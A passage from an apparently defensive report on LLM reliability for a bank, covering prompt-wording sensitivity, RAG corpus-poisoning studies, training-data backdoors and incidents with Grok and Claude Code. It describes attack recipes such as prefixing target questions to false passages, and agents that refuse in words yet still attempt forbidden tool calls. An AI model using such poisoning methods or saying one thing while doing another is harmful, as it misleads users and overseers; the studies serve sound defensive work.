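$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

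where $D$ stands for the question and $P$ for the wording. Suppose one model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, while another gets every question right under eight wordings out of ten. Both score 80%, and both have a total variance of 0.16. For the first model all of it comes from the questions, and for the second all of it comes from the wording. In most of the open models, about half of the variance came from wording, and in the two commercial models more than a quarter did. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version of a question only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance.

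Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to wording. Its average loss under the most damaging word-level changes fell from 2.8 points to 2.4. In programming tasks, two open models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that small changes of phrasing can alter clinical advice, but the measured effects are much milder than the warning suggests. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, gave valid responses to 98–99% of 100 exam questions in their original form and to 93–95% after a change of sentence structure. Some of the wording changes also altered the meaning. For example, Alkaeed lists "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the body.

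### Whether larger models are steadier

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording, so a bank can't count on solving the problem by renting one. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the average loss was 11.5 points for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and 5.7 for the one with 70 billion. But across Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion weights, the loss rose from 4.6 points to 6.6, then fell to 3.6. When Su and colleagues varied the separator on a test of common sense, the larger Llama's scores spread over 40 points and the smaller one's over 29.

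For the thesis, Sadrieh trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 templates written by people. Sadrieh then measured how much of the variation on single questions can't be explained by some templates being better overall than others. For example, if template A gets 12 questions right that B gets wrong, and B gets 8 right that A gets wrong, their scores on 100 questions differ by only 4 points although 20 answers differ. The difference in scores therefore leaves 80% of the variation unexplained. The unexplained share averaged 54% across Sadrieh's models. It fell with size, from 57% to 53% in the Llama models and from 66% to 41% in the Qwen models, but the training method could account for this, because Sadrieh retrained all the weights of the small models and only added a small set of weights to the large ones. The measure also describes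 the kind of variation but gives little information about the amount.

The average of 54% is still useful in practice. The wording that works best on most questions can be the worst for a particular question, so if the digital team compares two drafts of its prompt on a handful of examples, it may choose the draft that suits those examples rather than the one that works better overall.

### Long prompts and many rules

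Real system prompts contain many instructions. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. The rules specified details such as the number of paragraphs, the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid, so software could check each one. Eliav wrote every set of rules in four formats (plain text, prose, a table, and Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols) and ran 960 trials per model.

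Format mostly made little difference. The gap between Markdown and plain text was usually about two points or less, and which one scored higher often changed as the number of rules grew. Gemini Flash was an exception. When it was given 40 or more rules in prose or a table, its compliance fell sharply, by 18 points in one case, and its output often contained a fragment of internal checking instead of the essay. Moving the same rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

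The number of rules mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays when there were 10 rules, 75% when there were 20 and 24% when there were 40. With 80 rules it never did, and no other model did so in more than 2% of essays. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of essays. But compliance with each rule seems to have fallen too, even though the mix of rules got easier as the lists grew. If its failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5 followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Hard structural rules made up half of the shortest list but only an eighth of the list of 40.

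A new line in a prompt can therefore do what its author intended and still make the model a little less likely to follow the existing lines, including the one that forbids investment advice. A reviewer who tests only the new line would miss that. Eliav's rules were mostly about particular words, and a bank's prompt has fewer rules of that kind, so the effect may be a different size there.

Eliav also varied the format of reference material in the context. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models almost always found the facts they needed in every format. At a nominal 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly from plain text and 82–87% from the other formats. The invented bank's assistant reads about a page of retrieved text, far less than the length at which format began to matter.

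### Instructions meant to change behaviour

Most experiments so far test changes that should make no difference, but Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, changed what the system prompt asked for. They tested six models as agents, which can call tools to query a database or export a file, for example. Each agent had a role in one of six fields, such as assistant to a wealth management firm, and received seven requests for restricted data. Most requests used a trick, such as a claim to be a senior official or a made-up emergency.

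Every agent ran with three versions of its system prompt. The neutral version told it to use the available tools to help the user. The safety version added three sentences, which told it to check that an action was authorised, to leave personal data alone without permission, and to explain a refusal. The tool-encouraging version added three different sentences, beginning "Always call the relevant tools first". The table gives the share of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call, from about 750 runs per cell:

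| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

In the finance scenarios alone, GPT-5.2's share of safe runs ranged from 14% to 85%. Hua and colleagues' objection has little force here, because software checked which tools the agent called, not how it phrased its answer. Usama and Chang found that safety prompts altered few layers in the older models they measured, but here three sentences about safety raised the share of safe runs in every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points.

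The prompts worked mainly by changing whether the agents used tools at all. GPT-5.2 called no tool in 22% of neutral runs, 67% of safety runs and 2% of tool-encouraging runs. When it did call one, the safe share stayed between 11% and 15%, so the safety sentences apparently didn't make it much better at distinguishing permitted calls from forbidden ones. The improvement is still real, since calling no tool is a good response to a request for restricted data. It is unclear how the safety sentences affect legitimate requests. Cartagena and Teixeira included such requests but counted forbidden calls, not completed tasks, so an agent that had stopped doing useful work would have been counted as safe.

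On those legitimate requests, agents made forbidden calls in 1.8% of runs with the neutral prompt, 1.9% with the safety prompt and 7.7% with the tool-encouraging one. In one run, DeepSeek was asked only to check a single logging setting. It did so, then requested the entire configuration, including secrets. A digital team that wanted more complete answers might well add a sentence about using every available tool, and a colleague who read it would probably see nothing wrong.

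With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but still attempted the forbidden call in 211 of them. A test that checked only the text of the agents' replies would have counted many of those runs as safe.

The experiment has clear limits. The tools were imitations that returned data to anyone, most of the requests were hostile, and ordinary customers' questions would probably produce smaller differences. Each version of the prompt had only one wording, so the results don't show how similar the effect would be for other sentences with the same meaning. The experiment also partly tested the wording of users' requests. Half of them named the tool to use and half only described the goal, which made no significant difference for five of the six models but a 10-point difference for GPT-5.2.

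### Changing the prompt and changing the model

Three of these studies changed both the prompt and the model, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study and outcome | Same model, different prompts | Same prompt, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues: accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points over 12 templates | 13 points between the weakest and strongest of seven models, on average over the templates |
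| Romanou and colleagues: accuracy on six benchmarks | Loss of 0 to 5.7 points under the worst paraphrase | 38 points between the weakest and strongest of eight models |
| Cartagena and Teixeira: runs without a forbidden tool call | 21 to 57 points between three system prompts | 57 to 59 points between six models |

The choice of model matters far more than rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. A bank that wants its assistant to answer more factual questions correctly should focus on choosing a model, and has little to gain from formally approving every rephrasing.

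The choice of model and the choice of prompt have effects of similar size on conduct. In Cartagena and Teixeira's results, the model accounts for 51% of the variance in the 18 percentages, the prompt for 33%, and particular combinations of the two for 15%. Most of the model's share comes from Claude, which avoided tools more than the others did. Among the other five models, the choice of model accounts for 2% of the variance, the prompt for 68% and combinations for 30%. These shares depend on the prompts that the researchers picked, two of which pull in opposite directions, and three milder prompts would have given the models a larger share. Still, for someone choosing among those five models, the wording of the prompt would have mattered more to safety than the choice of model.

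The 30% for combinations comes largely from DeepSeek. The three sentences that encouraged tool use lowered GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 16% but raised DeepSeek's from 21% to 50%. DeepSeek's share rose because it called fewer tools in response, which Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain. A reviewer would not have predicted this from reading the sentences, so reading an edit is not enough to be sure whether it will make a model more or less safe.

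## Controlled experiments on poisoned and faulty document collections

One to five false passages are often enough to make a RAG system give a wrong answer to a chosen question, even when the retrieval corpus holds millions of other passages. Researchers found this through corpus poisoning, which means planting documents in a test corpus to make the system give the answers they want. The attacks are much less effective when the corpus also contains several correct passages on the same question. Some of the results also apply to documents that are wrong by accident.

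### What makes a planted passage work

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, started this line of research. They reasoned that a planted passage $P$ must meet two conditions to produce a false answer $R$ to a question $Q$:

$$P \in \mathrm{Top}_k(Q,\,D\cup\{P\}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(Q,P)=R$$

Here $D$ is the original corpus and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ stands for the $k$ passages the search returns. The search must return the planted passage, and the model must give the false answer when given only that passage. A passage that meets the second condition is also more likely to produce the false answer when the model is given other passages too.

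Each planted passage has two parts. A language model writes about 30 words supporting the false answer, for example that Tim Cook of Apple has become the head of OpenAI. The attacker then puts the target question in front of this text, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. An attack on the invented bank could be a page headed "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad?" with the wrong fee underneath. Ordinary help pages use the same format, so a reviewer couldn't reject the page because of its format.

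The attacker in this experiment knows the question and can add text to the corpus, but can't read the corpus, inspect the search model or question the assistant. Zou and colleagues suggest the attacker could add text by editing a Wikipedia page, publishing a website that the system copies, or working inside the organisation. At the bank, about 200 staff and several outside publishers can already add text.

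Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five passages per question, and the system also retrieved five. Google's PaLM 2 model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. Across eight models and three sets of questions, this attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. The researchers also planted each part separately:

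| Planted text (NQ) | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false statement | 96% | 97% |

The 97% comes from a set-up that favours the attacker. The attacker planted as many passages as the system retrieved, so the model's context usually contained almost nothing else. The model repeated the claim those passages shared, as RAG prompts normally instruct.

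The middle row is more worrying for a bank that nobody is attacking. Those passages are false text on the relevant subject, with nothing added to make the search retrieve them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, false statements alone succeeded every time.

### Competition from correct passages

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of NQ questions, well below the 97% originally reported. Much of the shortfall came from the model that wrote the false passages, since success rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them.

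The researchers then added correct passages for each target question. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG and for the stronger version of CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that is designed to work with a single passage per question:

| Correct passages added per question | Passages in corpus | Planted passages among the five retrieved (PoisonedRAG) | Right answers (PoisonedRAG) | Success of PoisonedRAG | Success of CorruptRAG |
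|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,681,468 | about 4.8 | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| 5 | 2,681,968 | about 2.4 | 65% | 11% | 50% |
| 30 | 2,684,468 | about 1 | 89% | 3% | 20% |

The added passages reduced the attacks' success by taking places among the five that the model read. The size of the corpus can't explain the drop, because it grew by only about 0.1%. Each added passage also began with the target question, which made it more likely to be retrieved. Few real collections state one fact 30 times in that form, so the last row is close to a best case.

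The bank is probably closer to the first row for many of its fees. Well-kept documentation states each fact in one place so that staff have only one page to update, but this also leaves few other passages to support the correct one if a false one appears. Before the additions, the search found only one correct passage for most of the NQ questions.

The row with five added passages also shows how a contradictory corpus reduces accuracy. False and correct passages reached the model in roughly equal numbers, and the system gave the attacker's answer only 11% of the time. But it answered correctly 65% of the time, compared with 98% for the same corpus without the planted passages. In at least 24% of cases, it gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's. A test that checked only for the attacker's answer would miss most of this damage.

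Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks weakened in longer conversations, where software rewrites the customer's question before searching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted false passages much better than the other models they tested.

### One well-written passage in a large corpus

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) limited the attacker to one passage per question and required the passage to read naturally. The attack starts with a real passage on the subject, changes some of its words so the search still ranks it highly, and adds a sentence containing the false claim. In a corpus of 361,000 passages, it succeeded on 57.5% of 3,452 NQ questions. When Qian also limited PoisonedRAG to one passage, it succeeded on 48.2%.

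These figures combine the two conditions. For 76.8% of questions, the planted passage was among the five given to the model. If the false answer appeared only in those cases, the passage changed the answer in about three-quarters of them.

Qian also enlarged the corpus by adding more of Wikipedia. The attack's success rate fell from 59.8% with 100,000 passages to 53.4% with a million and 41.5% with 21 million. Making the corpus 210 times larger reduced the success rate by less than a third. Large organisations therefore can't rely on the size of their corpora to protect them, although organisations with small corpora are somewhat more exposed.

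The attack needs access to the inner workings of the search model, and its success rate averaged 39.3% when Qian prepared the passages with one search model and tried them on others. The false answer persisted through three rewordings of the question in only 38.9% of cases. The models that wrote the answers were all old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The attack tended to fail on facts that the models had learned firmly in training, such as the speed of light. By contrast, a model has little knowledge of its own about a bank's cash withdrawal fee that could contradict a false passage.

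*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in August, identifies reliance on inside access as a general weakness of this research. Many attacks assume the attacker can examine the search model or the language model, and it is uncertain how well they would work on deployed systems. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes full access to both. In Qian's comparison, its attack reached 62.8%, only about five percentage points more than SilentRetrieval, and produced much less natural text. The assumption is reasonable for a bank that uses a free, public search model, because an attacker can download the same one.

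### Systems with a re-ranker

Most earlier attacks did not account for re-ranking. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested six existing attacks on a system that found 100 candidate passages and re-ranked them to choose five. They planted five passages for each of 500 NQ questions. With Llama 3 writing the answers, the re-ranker cut PoisonedRAG's success from 72.6% to 34.8%.

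Two other attacks almost stopped working. One plants an instruction to give a certain answer, rather than planting a false statement, and its success rate fell from 67.2% to 2.4%. The simpler version of CorruptRAG uses passages that describe the correct answer as outdated and present the false one as an update. Its success rate fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. But Yang and colleagues also attached the target question to all 100 candidates before re-ranking, which removed the advantage of copying it into planted passages, so these figures overstate what an ordinary re-ranker would achieve alone.

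The researchers then wrote better passages by telling a language model to state the false answer first, use an authoritative tone, add supporting context and stay on topic. This attack required no access to the target system and succeeded on 63.0% of questions. With access to the re-ranker, they could also change a few characters per passage, about 1.3% of the text, which raised the success rate to 72.2%. A single planted passage of this kind still succeeded on 58.6% of questions.

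The system in this experiment answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly even without an attack, so the percentages can't be applied to a good commercial system. The recipe is more informative than the figures. An editor might give the same four rules to someone writing a help page, and a clearly written page that lists last year's fee would satisfy all of them.

### How much an attacker must know about the question

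Customers won't type the exact question that an attacker expects. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the wording an attacker needs. The experiments used SciFact (300 scientific claims and 5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (323 medical queries and 3,633 documents). They examined only which documents the search returned, and no model wrote answers.

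When the attacker knew the full wording and planted five documents, at least one reached the top ten for every SciFact query. For longer queries, averaging about 11 meaningful words, the researchers also tried planting only a few of those words, chosen at random. Two words were enough in 39.5% of cases and four words in 89.5%. An attacker who expects questions about "cash", "abroad", "debit" and "fee" may not need to guess the other words. However, reaching the top five of the bank's 800,000 passages should be harder than reaching the top ten of SciFact's 5,183 documents.

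Reaching the top ten doesn't guarantee a false answer. For 54.7% of the SciFact queries, the search that combined keywords with meaning also returned at least one relevant document. A model might then answer correctly, or the conflict might confuse it, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Sung and colleagues also planted documents for all the queries at once, and some appeared in the results for queries they were not written for. With one search method on NFCorpus, planted documents took an average of seven of the top ten places. The equivalent at a bank would be a batch of faulty pages, such as a product range imported with the wrong prices, which could affect questions nobody thought to test.

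### Percentages and numbers of documents

Studies often report the planted share of the corpus, which can be a misleading measure of the risk. For Sung and colleagues, the table gives the SciFact results:

| Experiment | Planted per question | Size of original corpus | Planted in total | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2,681,468 | 50 at a time | 0.002% | 97% false answers |
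| Qian, main test | 1 | 361,000 | 3,452 | 0.96% | 57.5% false answers |
| Qian, largest corpus | 1 | 21 million | 3,452 | 0.016% | 41.5% false answers |
| Sung and colleagues, one query at a time | 5 | 5,183 | 5 | 0.10% | Planted document in top ten for every query |
| Sung and colleagues, all queries together | 5 | 5,183 | 1,500 | 22% | Planted document in top ten for every query |

Qian's shares of 0.96% and 0.016% both represent one planted passage per question. The second is lower because the rest of the corpus is larger. Someone who wants to change one answer needs at most a handful of passages, however large the corpus is.

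One bad document among the bank's 40,000 is 0.0025% of the collection, and a reviewer who read 400 at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. It makes more sense for validators to start with the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm and read the passages the system retrieves for each. They should also count how many of those passages are correct, since a question that depends on a single passage is the easiest to corrupt.

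### Documents that are wrong by accident

None of these poisoning experiments used documents that had simply gone out of date. The nearest equivalent is a false passage that has not been adapted to rank highly in the search. In Zou and colleagues' tests, five such passages per question had a success rate of 69% on NQ. In Yang and colleagues' system, the rate was 37.0% without a re-ranker and 27.6% with one. When Qian added a false sentence to a single real passage without adjusting the other words, the rate was only 14.7%. An isolated error is therefore much less dangerous than one that staff have copied into several pages.

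An old fee page may do more harm than one would expect from these figures, because it closely resembles the current one. Suppose the old page lists a fee of £2 for a withdrawal abroad and the new one lists £3. The two sentences have nearly the same vector, so the search has almost no basis for ranking the newer one higher. If it returns both, the model has to choose between two fees. A date would help, but it may have ended up in a different passage when the software split the document.

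CorruptRAG's success suggests a remedy that nobody tested in these experiments. Its false passages succeeded so often partly because they described the correct answer as outdated. An accurate passage could likewise state, next to the new fee, that it replaces the old one from a certain date. This may work less well than deleting the old page, but the bank can't delete pages that an outside publisher controls.

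### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

A document can also cause trouble when everything in it is true and suitable for publication. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. The researchers used other models to judge both the answers and the paragraphs, and found that 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs contained nothing unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models:

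| Model | No documents | All documents safe | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents raised the risk most, but they were rare. Llama-3-8B gave 82% of its unsafe answers when the documents it received were safe. Sometimes the model repurposed harmless information, for instance by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Gemma looks like an exception mainly because it was bad at using documents; it refused to answer 22% of harmless questions.

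Some of the effect may come from the instructions rather than the documents. An and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling the model to answer from the documents whenever it had some. An instruction to complete a task may itself make refusals less likely, as with Cartagena and Teixeira's sentences about tools.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated some of these causes. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions, and checked how often the response contained the dangerous information:

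| Documents supplied | Responses containing the information (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| None | 6–26% |
| Wikipedia articles, one of which contains the answer | 41–91% |
| Articles on the same subject without the answer | 4–19% |
| Unrelated harmless articles | 0.3–3% |

In a separate check, three other models judged whether the responses were unsafe. Articles on the same subject made Qwen's responses clearly less safe and Phi's slightly less safe, while the other three tested models stayed near or below their usual rate of unsafe responses. The 2025 finding holds for only some models. Unrelated articles made every model safer, which counts against the idea that extra text alone weakens a model's training. The responses may also have been safer because those articles contained nothing the models could use to answer.

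Even so, the results are a reason to test the model together with the documents. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when an article contained the answer. A vendor that tested the model's safety without documents could easily have missed this. At the bank, a card network's guide to disputed payments is legitimate and useful, but it also explains what evidence the network accepts. A customer planning a false claim could ask the assistant to turn the guide into instructions.

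### Poisoned training data

Attackers can target the weights in a similar way by poisoning the model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others, weakens Zou and colleagues' 2024 argument that this would be difficult when the model came from a large technology company. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

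About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, so if its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in a million was planted. Percentages are therefore as misleading for training data as for a retrieval corpus. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

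The two attacks differ in most other respects. For the invented bank, the comparison looks like this:

| | Training data | Retrieval corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed | About 250 in models of up to 13 billion weights | One to five per question |
| Access needed | A source that the vendor collects for training | A source that the bank copies, or a staff account |
| Delay before it works | Until the vendor trains and releases a new model | Until the next nightly copy |
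| Who is affected | Every customer of the vendor, when the trigger appears | The bank's customers who ask a related question |
| How long it lasts | Until the vendor retrains or replaces the model | Until somebody removes the document |
| Who can remove it | The vendor | The bank |

Deleting a poisoned document from the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. The bank could switch to another model, but it couldn't repair this one, and it would have no record linking a strange answer to a particular training document. With a retrieval corpus, the bank can log the passages given to the model for each answer. Once it finds the bad passage, it can remove the source document and all its passages the same day.

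An assistant can still reveal content from a document after it has been deleted. Tran and colleagues describe research in which Microsoft's Copilot did this with a confidential document that was supposedly deleted. After a deletion, the bank should repeat the original question and check that the passage no longer comes up.

As with prompts, the ease of removing a document justifies lighter checks only if somebody notices the error in time. A customer told that a withdrawal costs £2 has no reason to doubt it until the £3 charge appears on a statement, and many won't complain about a pound. For an error like this, quick deletion is of little use without regular checks of the answers.

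## Incidents in deployed systems

Faulty prompts and retrieved text have caused public failures in widely used products. The operators said these failures involved no change to the model's weights. Where the operators gave dates, the faults lasted from several hours to about six days. Users and journalists noticed most of them first, even when the operator had reviewed or tested its changes beforehand.

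### Two unapproved edits to Grok's prompt

Four of the cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so outsiders see its mistakes more easily than those of most chatbots.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee thought the line would help and didn't ask anyone for confirmation. If xAI had a review process for prompts at the time, it didn't stop one person from making the change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that users found the line by asking Grok who spread the most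 misinformation and then asking about its "thought process", and that xAI removed the line after they pointed it out but didn't say how long it had been live.

Babuschkin mentioned no new controls and said that "the system is working as it should", since users could inspect the prompt. That leaves the public to review the prompt after release. Public review worked here because anyone could see what was wrong with the line.

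Removing the line may not have restored Grok's earlier answers. In tests two months later, Grok still didn't name Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, though it had before. xAI said the prompt hadn't changed, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may also have been using other controls, such as further training. A reviewer who checks only the prompt can't rule that out.

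The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has rejected, in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the name of HBO's streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had a review process for prompt changes this time, but the person who made the edit got around it. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the behaviour, and other journalists reproduced it. The behaviour lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

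xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. But it did not disclose who had made the edit or how that person had bypassed the review, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the extra checks closed the gap. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, welcomed publication cautiously, warning that it might turn out to be "transparency theater".

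The same edit may have affected other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The evidence for that instruction is weak because it came from Grok's description of its prompt. xAI did not confirm a connection.

### Discarded instructions return

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI rewrote Grok's published prompt, adding instructions to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video game villain and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Many people blamed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI deleted it.

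A few days later, xAI blamed different text. In its account, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI said it already tested each new model alone, then connected it to Grok's prompt and tools and tested the whole system, including against the range of personas on X. But at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software in the system added a set of discarded instructions to what the model read. xAI did not say whether the tests missed the fault or nobody ran them on this update.

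Staff saw bad replies the next morning and switched the public bot off at 3:13 pm, just over 16 hours after the update. They then ran ablations, which means that they removed parts of the instructions to find out what each part did. Of the 11 added lines, they named three as responsible:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply.
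- The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread instead of refusing to join in. The second and third lines could appear in almost any customer service prompt. The invented bank might well tell its assistant to match the customer's tone, and a colleague would probably approve the line, but on X some of the users whose tone Grok was matching were openly hateful.

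xAI deleted the added instructions and restructured the software. It also replayed the threads that had set off the bad replies, to confirm that the fault was gone. It announced additional monitoring and checks before release, but gave no details.

### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Critics doubted early on that a prompt could have caused this. Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that he thought a change in training was a more likely cause. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi was confident that the prompt's line on political incorrectness would not have affected ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way. The post also quotes an X user who noticed that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results.

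Both critics were writing about the published line, before xAI blamed the three unpublished ones. Their doubts still apply in part, because xAI still attributes everything to instructions, and nobody outside the company can repeat its ablations. The company's explanations had also been inconsistent. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. According to thezvi, Grok had given hostile answers about Jewish film executives before its worst posts appeared. If those answers came before the update, xAI's account doesn't explain them.

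Some evidence supports xAI's account. Grok's private chat reportedly behaved normally while the public bot did not, which suggests that the context was responsible if both used the same weights. The *New York Times* also ran something close to a controlled experiment, putting 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's system prompts from different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by the 11 July version. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok gave no answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. Prompt edits can therefore change Grok's political answers considerably, although these shifts fall well short of praising Hitler.

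If xAI's account is right, publishing the prompt gave the public an incomplete picture. Readers on GitHub focused on a line that xAI did not name among the causes, while other software was adding the harmful text. xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on 15 July. A bank that reviews and archives only its prompt file could have the same problem. To avoid it, the bank would need to log the full text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds.

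### Grok 4 searches for itself

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the joke about "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. xAI described both faults on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, and said that it had spotted them itself. Willison had already written about the searches for Musk's opinions, so outsiders had noticed at least that fault too. xAI did not say what tests it had run on such questions. The faults can have lasted six days at most before the company changed the prompt.

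The surname fault arose from posts and articles about the first incident, which became material for Grok's answers a few days later. It required no edit by xAI. xAI couldn't delete those pages, so it added instructions on how to treat them. It told Grok that outside sources could not be trusted on its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should avoid searching in such cases. It also told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI soon added "even when asked" to one of the instructions. A prompt that had passed its tests in June could therefore have needed changing in July because the web had changed.

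### A length limit in Claude Code

The best account of a small fault is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Anthropic's new model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, a programming assistant. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

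Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It released the instruction with the new model on 16 April. Users were already complaining about Claude Code's quality. While investigating these complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

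A single low score among many evaluations might be due to chance, although the drop appeared in both models. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it under the old prompt could have missed the problem. A reviewer who read the instruction would have expected shorter messages but had little reason to expect worse code.

Users had been complaining since early March, mostly because of two other changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, because its tests had shown much shorter waits with slightly less intelligent answers. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The other change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more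 than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug, which lasted 15 days.

Both faults were in the settings and software that connect the weights, prompt and retrieval corpus, not in those parts themselves, so an organisation that validated each part separately could overlook them. The caching bug did alter the context, by removing text that the model needed. Both faults lasted far longer than the length limit did.

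Anthropic then announced new controls on prompt changes:

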